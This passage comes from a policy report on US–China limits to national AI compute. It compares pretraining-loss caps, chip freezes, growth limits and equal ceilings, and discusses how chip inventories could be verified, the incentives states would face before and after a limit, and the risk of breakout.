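The record also shows a recent acceleration that hardware totals would not reveal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this loss on a small sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the choice of sample caused the acceleration but allows that it might have.

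Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, he sees three problems. Loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number by changing the training mix or the format of the test. And a limit would push them toward reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. His figures for four OpenAI models show how much loss can miss:

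| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but ranks third in capability. Under a limit of 0.90, OpenAI could have released o3 but not GPT-4.5.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much models improve when their loss stays the same. In a sample of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, Ivanov found a gain of 6.9 points a year at fixed loss on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If this result holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. He thinks that is far from certain, particularly if a limit left later training as the only way to improve.

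A developer could also cheat a limit on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. The three still support the proposal, but would prefer that it also limit research on pre-training algorithms. Otherwise, companies would accumulate methods they were not yet allowed to use and could catch up quickly once the limit ended.

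Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A common limit on loss between countries would work like an equal ceiling on capability, so the leader would reach it first and have to wait. The limit would not reduce the leader's advantage in chips for running models. The two governments would also need a common test, because each company now measures loss on its own data.

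### Whether efficiency gains favor the leader or the follower

The leader can run more experiments, and the follower can copy the findings. Developers copy by reading papers, hiring people, stealing secrets or training a model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). The speed of copying matters more than the number of experiments.

Suppose a freeze holds the stocks at 9 and 1, and the leader's methods improve sixfold a year. A follower that copied nothing and had the same research labor would work with a ninth of the compute, so on the formula Tadepalli uses, its methods would improve only about twofold a year. After three years the leader would have some 260 times as much effective compute. If the follower instead copied everything with a delay of six months, the ratio would be

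9 × 6^0.5 ≈ 22,

and it would stay there. A freeze on chips thus preserves a ratio of nine to one in hardware, but the ratio in effective compute depends on how well the leader keeps its secrets.

Measured in time, fast progress is kinder to the follower. With no delay in copying, a ninefold lead in frozen hardware is worth

ln(9) / ln(6) ≈ 1.2 years

of better algorithms. The follower reaches any given level of capability 1.2 years after the leader, or 1.7 years after with a six-month delay. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the hardware lead alone would be worth more than three years. This assumes that each country's training runs are in proportion to its stock.

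A follower can make a lot of progress using public knowledge, judging by Patel and Han's experiment, in which all of the gains came from methods and data that anyone could use. Limits might help the follower further. Larsen and colleagues warn that the unused methods a company accumulates under a cap could leak or be stolen, speeding up other developers. But methods that work best in large runs favor whoever has the chips for such runs, unless a cap holds both countries to runs of the same size.

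Efficiency gains seem likely to favor the follower as long as methods keep spreading within months. China would then lose more from American secrecy than from an efficiency rate of six instead of three. If companies kept their best methods secret for years, the leader's extra experiments would give it a much larger advantage, and an equal ceiling on chips would no longer lead to nearly equal capability.

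## How could each kind of limit be verified?

A gross additions limit would be the easiest to verify, because inspectors would only have to count new chips, nearly all of which come from a few factories. A stock cap would require an inventory of every chip already in place. A percentage growth limit would require both that inventory and a count of new chips, because a country's allowance depends on its baseline. A cap on training runs would be the hardest to verify, because inspectors would have to find the chips and then learn what their owners were doing with them.

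The table shows what inspectors would need to know under each rule.

| Rule | Chips already in place | New chips | Retired chips | What the chips are doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze or equal ceiling | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Percentage growth limit | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Net increment limit | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gross additions limit | no | yes | no | no |
| Cap per training run | yes | yes | yes | yes |

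A gross limit loses much of this advantage if it comes with the fixed retirement age that would suit a trailing power. Inspectors would then need to know when each existing chip entered service and have proof that its owner destroyed it on time.

The calculations below are this report's own. In them, as before, the leader has 9 units of compute and the trailing power has 1. One unit equals 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

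### Finding the chips already in place

Outsiders can learn some things about a country's chips without its permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, while others need its approval.

Satellite images can be taken without approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of AI data centers, including one in Memphis, with the companies' announcements. The two often didn't match, so permits and published construction schedules are not enough on their own. But the images don't show which chips are inside a building, so an exact count requires someone to go inside. Power use narrows the estimate, but a site whose chips do twice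 as much work per watt as another's has twice the capacity for the same electricity.

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out how such a count could work. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. It would also submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

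Larger clusters are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding clusters with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. For the smaller sites they rely on the country's own authorities, who can require owners to report their chips, examine sales records and interview technicians. This works well when a company hides chips from its government, but much less well when the government itself hides them, because it also runs the search. Their draft therefore adds foreign inspectors, inspections at short notice and protection for whistleblowers.

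*Introducing Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips for an inventory. Most are in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and investigators would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

Alexander applies the missing 1.5 percent both to China's chips and to all existing chips. For China's chips alone, that is 27,000 H100-equivalents. The two countries' combined stock is ten times China's, so 1.5 percent of it is 270,000, which would be 15 percent of China's stock if all the missing chips were there. Even 27,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about 54 days, which is more operations than it took to train most of the Claude models of 2026.

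Missing the same percentage of chips leaves more of them uncounted in a larger stock. If inspectors missed 1.5 percent of American chips, they would miss 243,000 H100-equivalents, more than an eighth of China's entire stock. China would therefore have good reason to demand a more complete inventory of American chips than it offered of its own.

Nobody outside China can estimate its compute nearly that accurately today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production, and between 1.5 and 2.8 million once smuggled chips are included. A 50 percent growth limit would therefore let China add between about 750,000 and 1.4 million in the first year, depending on the estimate used. Under an equal ceiling of 9 units, or about 16 million H100-equivalents, this uncertainty would hardly matter for several years,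 because China would be far below the ceiling on any estimate.

An inventory can probably leave out ordinary phones and computers. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander reports a Plan A estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run spread across many locations reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

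Military hardware is harder to verify. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify several kinds of AI agreement, but sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. A national total that excluded such devices would be easier to agree on and would miss little compute, as long as most accelerators are in data centers.

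An inventory records where a chip is but not who rents it, so a rule that counted compute by user would need the customer records of every large cloud company. Chinese companies rent much of their foreign compute in Southeast Asia, so governments there would have to let inspectors into data centers in their countries even if they had no part in negotiating the limit.

### Counting new chips

New chips are easier to count because they all pass through a narrow supply chain. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues would place monitors at the plants that make processors and memory, and at the later stages of packaging, testing and server assembly. They would then track each chip until a declared data center installed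 it. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The best place to count AI chips is probably the packaging step, which joins the processor to its memory, because each finished package is roughly one accelerator. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and specialized components for multiplying matrices. They would also need to test the performance of each new chip model, because the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing capacity.

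Scher and colleagues would also let the countries that run the agreement limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow countries to replace old chips and expand modestly, but it would keep any country from building up enough chips to race ahead if it left the agreement. This would in effect limit gross additions worldwide, and negotiators could divide the total into national allowances.

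Some of the necessary record-keeping already exists. According to Astral Codex Ten, American rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to check their customers' identities, much as banks do, and to have an outside laboratory confirm that chips perform no better than reported. The US government introduced these rules along with its decision to sell some chips to China. Plan A would go further by requiring factories, buyers and data centers to register with the government and accept inspections, and requiring buyers to get permission before reselling chips. Alexander guesses that this would raise chip prices by a few percent, which is small compared with the 30 percent annual fall in the price of a given amount of computing power.

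A factory's records show only how many chips it made, but a national limit depends on where they ended up. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 across the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 shows why inspectors would have to compare shipments with what they find on site, though it doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the chips to China.

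Epoch AI used a similar comparison to estimate smuggling as a whole. It used indictments and press reports to estimate how many chips left legal supply chains, and separately used the number of sellers and the size of their deals to estimate how many were on sale in China's gray market. One method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the other about 700,000. The main uncertainty was how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess was that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of the diverted chips, but it considered shares from 10 to 80 percent.

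### American and Chinese supply chains

Most American accelerators come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so TSMC's records would cover nearly all of them. But the company supplies the whole world, and inspectors would still have to follow the chips to the United States or elsewhere. China would also need some access to the factories, which is awkward because Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and would not want to treat it as a party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent that Taiwan, though not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States. Taiwan would probably find an international team more acceptable than Chinese inspectors at its most valuable company.

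China's own accelerators come increasingly from domestic factories, such as SMIC's. Few of these chips seem to leave the country, so counting them at the factory would show roughly how many domestic chips China installs. But outsiders know little about the output, and American estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differed by a factor of four. For a more accurate count, American inspectors would have to enter the factories that American export controls are designed to hold back. Beijing would surely worry that they would report on much more than the number of chips.

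Monitoring high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in China would not be enough either. About half of Huawei's chips for 2026 use slower memory, so inspectors who counted only HBM would miss them. Many of Huawei's other 2026 chips depend on a stockpile of foreign HBM. A country with stockpiled parts can keep assembling chips after monitoring begins at the plants that made them, so even a limit on gross additions would require inspectors to count unused components.

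Legally imported and smuggled chips together still account for about half of the compute inside China, according to ChinaTalk's figures. For the next few years, the United States would therefore need to watch both Chinese factories and the flow of chips across China's borders. If Chinese production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case, the factories will become much more important, and Washington will learn less and less about China's compute from American companies' customer records.

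### How errors affect each limit

Verifying growth by comparing two inventories works badly, because errors in both counts affect the result. If the relative errors in two yearly estimates of a country's stock are e₀ and e₁, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the growth rate is roughly

C(1) / C(0) × √(e₀² + e₁²).

Suppose that a country's stock really grows by 20 percent and that each estimate has an error of 10 percent. The standard error is then

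1.2 × √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.17,

or 17 percentage points. Inspectors would measure growth of 20 percent, give or take 17 points, so they could easily report 3 percent or 37 percent.

Estimates of a single year's growth are far too imprecise to enforce a 20 percent limit. Inspectors who wanted to be reasonably sure of a violation might wait until measured growth was two standard errors above the limit, but a country's compute would typically have to grow by about 67 percent in a year to reach that point. Averaging over five years would reduce the error to about 3.4 points a year, but by then a violator would have had five years of extra growth.

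Counting the new chips directly is much better. Ignoring retirements, the growth rate is the year's additions divided by the baseline. If each has an independent error of 10 percent, the combined error is 14 percent of the growth rate instead of 14 percent of the whole stock:

0.2 × √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.03.

A percentage limit is practical to verify if inspectors take one good inventory at the start and then count production and imports. This reduces the error from 17 percentage points to about 3, and growth of 28 percent would be large enough to detect.

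Errors in the baseline remain, though, and a percentage limit makes them grow. If inspectors overestimate the leader's 9 units by 10 percent, they allow it 0.9 units too much on the first day. If the allowance then grows by 50 percent a year, the excess reaches 6.8 units after five years. The same percentage error for the trailing power would grow to only about 0.8 units. Each country would also have a motive to inflate its baseline deliberately, which could add to these errors.

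Absolute limits have a similar problem when inspectors rely on inventories alone. Under a net increment limit of one unit a year, if the leader goes from 9 units to 10 and each estimate has an error of 10 percent, the measured increase has a standard error of about 1.3 units, which is more than the increase. For the trailing power, going from 1 unit to 2, the error is only 0.2 units. Counting additions and retirements separately reduces the leader's error to about 0.2 units too, if it retires a tenth of its stock. Without such a count, an equal net increment limit would be several times harder to enforce against the leader than against the trailing power.

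The errors so far are random, and a constant undercount behaves quite differently. If inspectors find 80 percent of a country's chips each year, a stock that grows from 1 unit to 1.2 appears to grow from 0.8 to 0.96. The growth rate comes out at exactly 20 percent, since the missing share cancels:

(0.8 × 1.2) / (0.8 × 1) = 1.2.

If inspectors missed a constant share of a country's chips, the country could exceed a cap on its total stock and still appear to comply. Under an equal ceiling of 9 units, a country whose inspectors see 80 percent of its chips could hold 11.25 units. A constant undercount would also weaken a limit on gross additions. If inspectors missed 20 percent of new chips, a country allowed to add 1.8 units a year could install 2.25.

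However, the share of chips that inspectors find is unlikely to stay constant. It should rise as inspectors gain experience and fall if a country begins to hide its new chips. If the share rose from 80 to 90 percent, true growth of 20 percent would look like 35 percent, and a country could seem to break the rule because it had become more open. If the share fell from 90 to 80 percent, the same growth would look like 7 percent. Negotiators could protect honest countries by letting them correct the baseline when inspectors discover old chips, but these corrections would need limits.

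Inspectors who took only yearly inventories would have as much trouble distinguishing growth from error under a freeze as under a growth limit. Under a freeze, they would do better to check that each new chip replaced an old one of equal performance. An equal ceiling would allow more error in measuring the trailing power's stock. With a standard error of 10 percent, an estimate of 7.5 units would still be two standard errors below a ceiling of 9. At 50 percent annual growth, China would take about five years to reach 7.5 units, so the parties would have time to improve the count before it mattered. The leader would start at the ceiling, so its inventory would need to be accurate immediately.

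### Checking what the chips are doing

To verify a cap on training runs, inspectors need evidence about the work itself. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), they must check that a developer has described its declared work truthfully, that the declared work accounts for everything known data centers did, and that no large data centers are hidden. If a rule concerns what models can do, inspectors must also check the developer's test results.

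Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and proposed six layers of verification. If fully built, each could verify compliance more or less independently, so a violator would have to defeat all of them.

| Layer | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A record of what each chip computed | Some are common, but using them for verification raises unsolved problems |
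| Network taps | The data that chips exchange | Pilots under way |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work matches total activity | Technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations that staff know about | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Already exists |

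The layers that depend on people could come first, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government with a few loyal accomplices. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers improve them substantially. They also limited their analysis to thousands of chips running for months, which covers today's frontier training but not a very low cap such as MIRI's.

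A lower cap requires more complete accounts, so an audit that is good enough for a cap of 10^27 operations could be nearly useless for a cap of 10^24. Suppose that inspectors at Colossus 2, which has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, can account for 95 percent of the site's computing. At 40 percent of peak speed, the remaining 75,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 operations in about six months, 10^26 in 19 days, and 10^24, which is MIRI's cap, in under five hours.

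Inspectors might avoid some of this accounting by making large-scale training impractical. Scher and colleagues propose letting them restrict how fast chips exchange data, because training usually needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers simple ways to hinder training, such as unplugging the cables between racks, regularly erasing memory and recomputing a sample of outputs to confirm that they came from a finished model. Its strict conditions for success include wiping memory every few minutes and leaving less than 0.01 percent of the output capacity available for hidden data. The author knew of no prototype that met them.

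Network taps are closer to being ready for use, at least at the edge of a data center. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya calculates that the upfront cost of tapping a data center's connections to the outside world would be less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price. These taps could help show that several sites were not working on the same training run. Taps on the much heavier traffic between chips would reveal more about the work inside, but Cankaya thinks they would probably require a gradual rollout.

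Companies have begun to build test systems, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is putting network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s and recomputing some of the work to check whether it matches what the operator declared. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Both companies would benefit from demand for such equipment, and a rack is far smaller than a data center with a million chips. Still, a published test by independent attackers is the kind of evidence governments would need.

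Plan A assumes that monitoring equipment for data centers would take one or two years to be ready. Scher and colleagues expect that secure controls inside the chips would take two to five years to develop and another one or two to fit to existing chips. Until then, they would rely on inspectors with continuous physical access.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors would be enough. The United States and China would each send people into the other's AI companies, who could read work logs, code, internal messages and records of computing use. Companies already keep most of these records, and AI systems could search them for signs of a violation. To catch projects outside the inspected companies, auditors would compare the main chip suppliers' production and sales records with the compute each country had declared.

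One objection to inspections is that the inspectors would learn trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that both governments can already steal most of what they want through hacking or employees. That may be true of many secrets, but legal access would be faster and more complete, and the country with the better methods would lose more. Under a freeze, if algorithms improved sixfold a year, ending a six-month delay in copying them would raise China's effective compute from about a 22nd of the leader's to a ninth. China would gain from mutual inspection even if nobody broke the rules, so the United States would probably prefer to wait for equipment that can check a training run without revealing the methods used.

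American and Chinese researchers have started to look for verification methods that both sides could trust. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) compares approaches based on oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure. It concludes that finding practical arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. Governments that wanted a limit sooner could still count new chips, provided that Taiwan and China let inspectors into their factories.

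## How would states behave before and after a limit took effect?

A freeze or a percentage growth limit, unlike an equal ceiling, would give countries a reason to build as fast as they could before it took effect, because what they held on the first day would determine what they could hold later. Once a growth limit was in force, countries that lost any unused allowance at the end of each year would have a reason to use all of it, even when they had little need for more chips. If the agreement collapsed, the country with the most working chip factories could build up fastest. In the examples below, the leader again starts with 9 units of compute and the trailing power with 1.

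### Building up the baseline

Suppose a country installs one extra unit of compute just before the baseline date. The table shows how much more compute it could lawfully have five years later if it used its full allowance.

| Rule | Extra compute after five years |
|---|---|
| 50% growth limit | 7.6 units |
| Freeze | 1 unit |
| Net increment limit | 1 unit |
| Gross additions limit, a fifth retires each year | 0.3 units |
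| Equal ceiling | none for a country at the ceiling |

A country gains most from a larger baseline under a percentage limit, because each extra chip in the baseline increases the number the country may add every year. Under an equal ceiling, extra chips get it to the ceiling sooner but do not raise the ceiling.

A country could also benefit from declaring chips that do not exist, if inspectors failed to notice. Under a freeze, it could later build one real unit for each unit it over-declared. Under an equal ceiling, it would gain nothing by over-declaring and would do better to hide chips. A percentage limit would reward a country for first exaggerating its stock and then concealing part of the stock's growth.

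A cap on training runs would cause a different rush. MIRI's draft exempts existing models, so developers would hurry to finish large models before the start date. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their final agreement in stages, which would give developers more warning.

A race to build up baselines would favor the leader. If talks lasted a year and the leader kept growing 2.6-fold a year, its stock would rise from 9 units to 23.4. The trailing power, adding half a unit, would go from 1 to 1.5. A freeze signed then would fix the ratio at nearly 16 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

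Negotiators could backdate the baseline, as Nardo did for training runs. With a 50 percent growth limit counted from the start of the talks, the leader would be allowed 13.5 units when it already had 23.4. It would then have to stop growing its compute for about 1.4 years, and its companies would presumably fight hard against that.

Plan A also rewards a large baseline in a less obvious way. Each country would keep a reserve of compute that survives if the deal collapses. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, suggests setting the reserves in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the reserve shares as 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent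 by 2040, so a collapse then would take the ratio from under two to one back to ten to one. If a government doubted that the deal would last, it would want as large a share of compute as possible before signing.

### Chinese purchases ahead of export restrictions

Chinese companies have repeatedly stocked up when they expected the United States to restrict sales. Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a possible ban. Nvidia's sales to China for the whole preceding fiscal year were $17.1 billion, according to GuruFocus' *Chinese Tech Giants Place $16B in Nvidia AI Chip Orders*. IFP estimated the orders at about 1.3 million chips, enough to more than double China's stock of H20s. Because H20s are slow, those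 chips add only about 0.1 units of compute.

Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reported that the three companies had requested around one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. The orders were worth more than $12 billion. Several billion dollars' worth shipped before the restrictions took effect in April, but much of the rest never arrived. Some of the rush was ordinary demand, because DeepSeek's success had made Chinese companies want more compute. But an executive told Nikkei Asia that every major Chinese tech company had been stockpiling H20s.

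News of planned American controls on high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before they took effect in December 2024, and by IFP's account Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth.

The buying has since spread to the machines that make chips. In September 2026, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 relayed a Financial Times report that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC had bought enough deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before the most advanced, for three years of expansion (*中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量*, 2026). Benchmark.pl's *Chińczycy rzucili się na sprzęt Holendrów. Chcą zrobić zapasy na 3 lata* (2026) described Chinese companies as buying in bulk before they lose access. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which estimates that up to 90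 DUV scanners a year may have reached China.

An export ban cuts off a country's supply of chips, while a treaty limit restricts what the country may own. Both make chips bought beforehand more valuable, but a treaty would give buyers far more notice. The American export rule of November 2026 took effect three days after publication, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Two governments could hardly negotiate a limit on national compute that quickly or quietly.

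The supply of chips would constrain the rush to buy them before a limit took effect, as it did with the H20s. IFP wrote in 2025 that Nvidia could already sell every chip it made. If that is still true, American companies wanting a larger baseline would mostly have to outbid customers in other countries, and the United States' share of the world's compute would rise faster than the world total.

### Allowances that lapse

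Under a percentage limit based on each year's actual stock, one slow year lowers the maximum stock a state can have in every later year. Suppose the limit is 50 percent and the trailing power can only replace its retired chips in the first year. It ends that year with 1 unit of compute instead of 1.5. After five years it can have at most 5.1 units instead of 7.6, and after ten years 38 instead of 58. Its maximum remains a third lower than it would have been, and the leader's advantage is 13.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

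A country loses less by missing a year under the absolute limits. With a net increment limit of one unit a year, a missed year leaves it permanently one unit short, but the shortfall doesn't grow. With a limit of 1.8 units a year on gross additions and a fifth of the stock retiring each year, missing the first year leaves it 1.8 units short at first but only 0.7 units short after five years, because most of the chips it failed to install would have retired by then. Under an equal ceiling, the unused room stays available.

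A country that might lose its unused allowance has good reason to fill it, even by buying chips it has no immediate use for or keeping old ones plugged in. The United States, as the leader, would have the same incentive. If investment slumped and American companies wanted only 20 percent growth one year, the country's maximum compute in every later year would be a fifth lower. Washington might subsidize data centers to avoid that, and a treaty meant to slow AI would then make it grow faster than it would under market demand alone.

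Letting unused allowances lapse would also make export bans more powerful. If the leader refused to sell chips for a single year, a trailing power that depended on imports could permanently lose up to a third of its permitted stock. China would probably respond by stockpiling chips and parts so that it could use its full allowance even in a year when imports fell short.

### Banking unused growth

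If allowances instead compound from the baseline, countries can save unused growth for later, so they have no reason to install chips early. However, they could then add a lot of compute at once. Under a 50 percent limit, a trailing country that added no compute for three years could legally go from 1 unit to 5.1 in the fourth year. A leader that did the same could go from 9 units to 45.6, adding about two and a half times as much in one year as it would at the recent pace.

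The country would need the chips, but it could have stored them over the three years. Other countries might also struggle to tell a lawful surge from the start of a breakout.

Surges matter because more compute could speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. Forethought's essay on Plan A cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute would make the explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, a fivefold surge would make it roughly three times as fast.

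A treaty could allow banking but limit how quickly countries draw on it. If a country could at most double its stock in any year, the trailing power that lost three years would need

3 × ln(1.5) / ln(2/1.5) ≈ 4.2 years

to return to its original path. Negotiators could also let only the trailing power bank growth, since most of the danger comes from the leader's much larger surge.

### Breakout

The chance that an agreement fails is high enough for both countries to plan for it. *Five counterintuitive insights* cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance within five years is about 29 percent.

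How much compute a country could add if the limit broke down depends on its chip factories. Under a growth limit, the factories can keep running at the permitted rate. Under a stock cap, they can only make replacements, produce for export or stand idle.

This comparison assumes that each country retires an eighth of its stock every year while the rule is in force. After five years, both withdraw and stop scrapping old chips. Each can then obtain only as many new chips as the rule let it install in the final year. Under the equal ceiling, the trailing power's stock grows 50 percent a year before the withdrawal. The leader's figure is listed first.

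| Rule | Stocks at withdrawal | Added in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 9 and 1 | 1.1 and 0.1 |
| Equal ceiling of 9 units | 9 and 7.6 | 1.1 and 3.2 |
| 50% growth limit | 68.3 and 7.6 | 28.5 and 3.2 |
| Net increment of 1 unit | 14 and 6 | 2.6 and 1.6 |
| Gross additions of 1.8 units | 11.6 and 7.5 | 1.8 and 1.8 |

The 50 percent growth limit leaves by far the largest factories, but withdrawal changes little at first because both countries were already building at nearly that rate. Under the equal ceiling, the trailing power would overtake the leader within a year of withdrawal, with 10.8 units of compute to 10.1, because its factories had been expanding while the leader's made only replacements.

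Idle factories would reverse that result. If the leader could restart all the factories that supplied it before the treaty, it would add about 14 units in the first year and reach 23. It would therefore have a strong reason to keep spare plants in working order, which is expensive unless someone buys the output. Exports could pay for some of them. On Epoch AI's figures, countries other than the United States and China have about a quarter as much compute as the United States, or 2.25 units. If they kept growing 2.6-fold, they would buy 3.6 units in the first year of the treaty, and a leader that withdrew could try to redirect those chips to itself. But most of them come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so the United States could not count on getting them all.

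A cap on training runs allows the fastest breakout, because a country that withdraws already has its chips and only has to start a larger run.

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict chip-making equipment more tightly than chips, in order to limit breakout. Members could normally sell one another chips, but equipment sales would have no presumption of approval. According to the commentary at If Anyone Builds It, chips last only a few years, while a factory can supply new ones for many years. The particular worry is that a country could join, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw.

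The reasoning holds even if chips last eight years. A shipment of half a unit adds that amount once, whereas a factory that makes half a unit a year can eventually sustain a stock of 4 units. China's purchases of DUV machines suggest that such a restriction might come too late to prevent much expansion. It could still matter afterward, since the Centre for Technology & Statecraft sees a 14-year gap between China's own prototypes and mass production.

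### Dismantling the chip supply

One participant in the online discussion of Plan A went further, proposing that the United States, its allies and China destroy many existing GPUs, the chip plants, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for building those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams. If the deal then failed, the participant expected that rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate another deal. Governments would also find factories much easier to control than new algorithms.

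One of Plan A's authors at the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried mainly about secret projects. A hidden project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage under Plan A, where lawful compute grows enormously. In a world without chip factories, the same project might be among the largest, and after a decade or so of better algorithms it could be close to automating AI research.

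The participant answered that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would not want a secret project, and that spies would probably find it. They also thought that such a project would run out of hardware because most GPUs break after about five years. Zeoli cites records showing failure rates under 1 percent a year, which makes that last point doubtful.

The two sides are weighing different dangers. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk that a secret project overtakes Plan A at around 20 percent, and the risk of breakdown or serious decline at 50 percent. This lends some support to dismantling chips, because it would slow the race after a breakdown. But the 20 percent applies to Plan A, and the risk would probably be higher if dismantling left so few lawful chips to compete with a secret project.

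Forethought leans toward a less drastic version that would ban new compute and chip plants, keep existing ones, and let AI improve slowly through software. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centers once companies had built them. The drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

Waiting makes dismantling harder, according to *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, because chip-making knowledge spreads and more chips go uncounted. The essay suggests that governments buy out the companies in the supply chain and pay people who hand over undeclared chips, perhaps well above the market price. Such a premium would encourage people to buy chips as soon as they expected the program, unless governments paid it only for chips bought before a date that had already passed.

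## What did earlier treaties do for the weaker side?

Earlier agreements narrowed the gap when they left the weaker side room to grow and that side was able to use it. The Montreal Protocol and the European Union's division of its Kyoto target created this room through explicit exemptions. An equal ceiling on missiles left the Soviet Union free to catch up with the United States in fitting multiple warheads to each missile. Britain and Germany discussed limiting the pace of battleship building before the First World War but never agreed. Their proposed limit is the closest precedent for a limit on growth.

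| Agreement or proposal | Who was behind | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German offer, 1909–12 | Germany | slower building, same planned fleet | no agreement |
| Naval holiday, 1912–13 | Germany | both sides skip a year's new ships | no agreement |
| SALT I, 1972 | United States in launchers, Soviet Union in warheads | launchers frozen at unequal levels | competition moved to warheads |
| Vladivostok, 1974 | Soviet Union in multiple-warhead missiles | same two ceilings for both | Soviet Union narrowed the gap |
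| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | developing countries | ten-year delay for low users | developing countries stopped using CFCs later |
| EU share-out of Kyoto, 2008–12 | poorer members | Portugal +27%, Greece +25%, Germany −21% | poorer members gained ground |

The calculations below that apply earlier treaties' rules to AI compute are this report's own. They start with 9 units of compute for the leader and 1 for the trailing power.

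### Germany's offer to build more slowly

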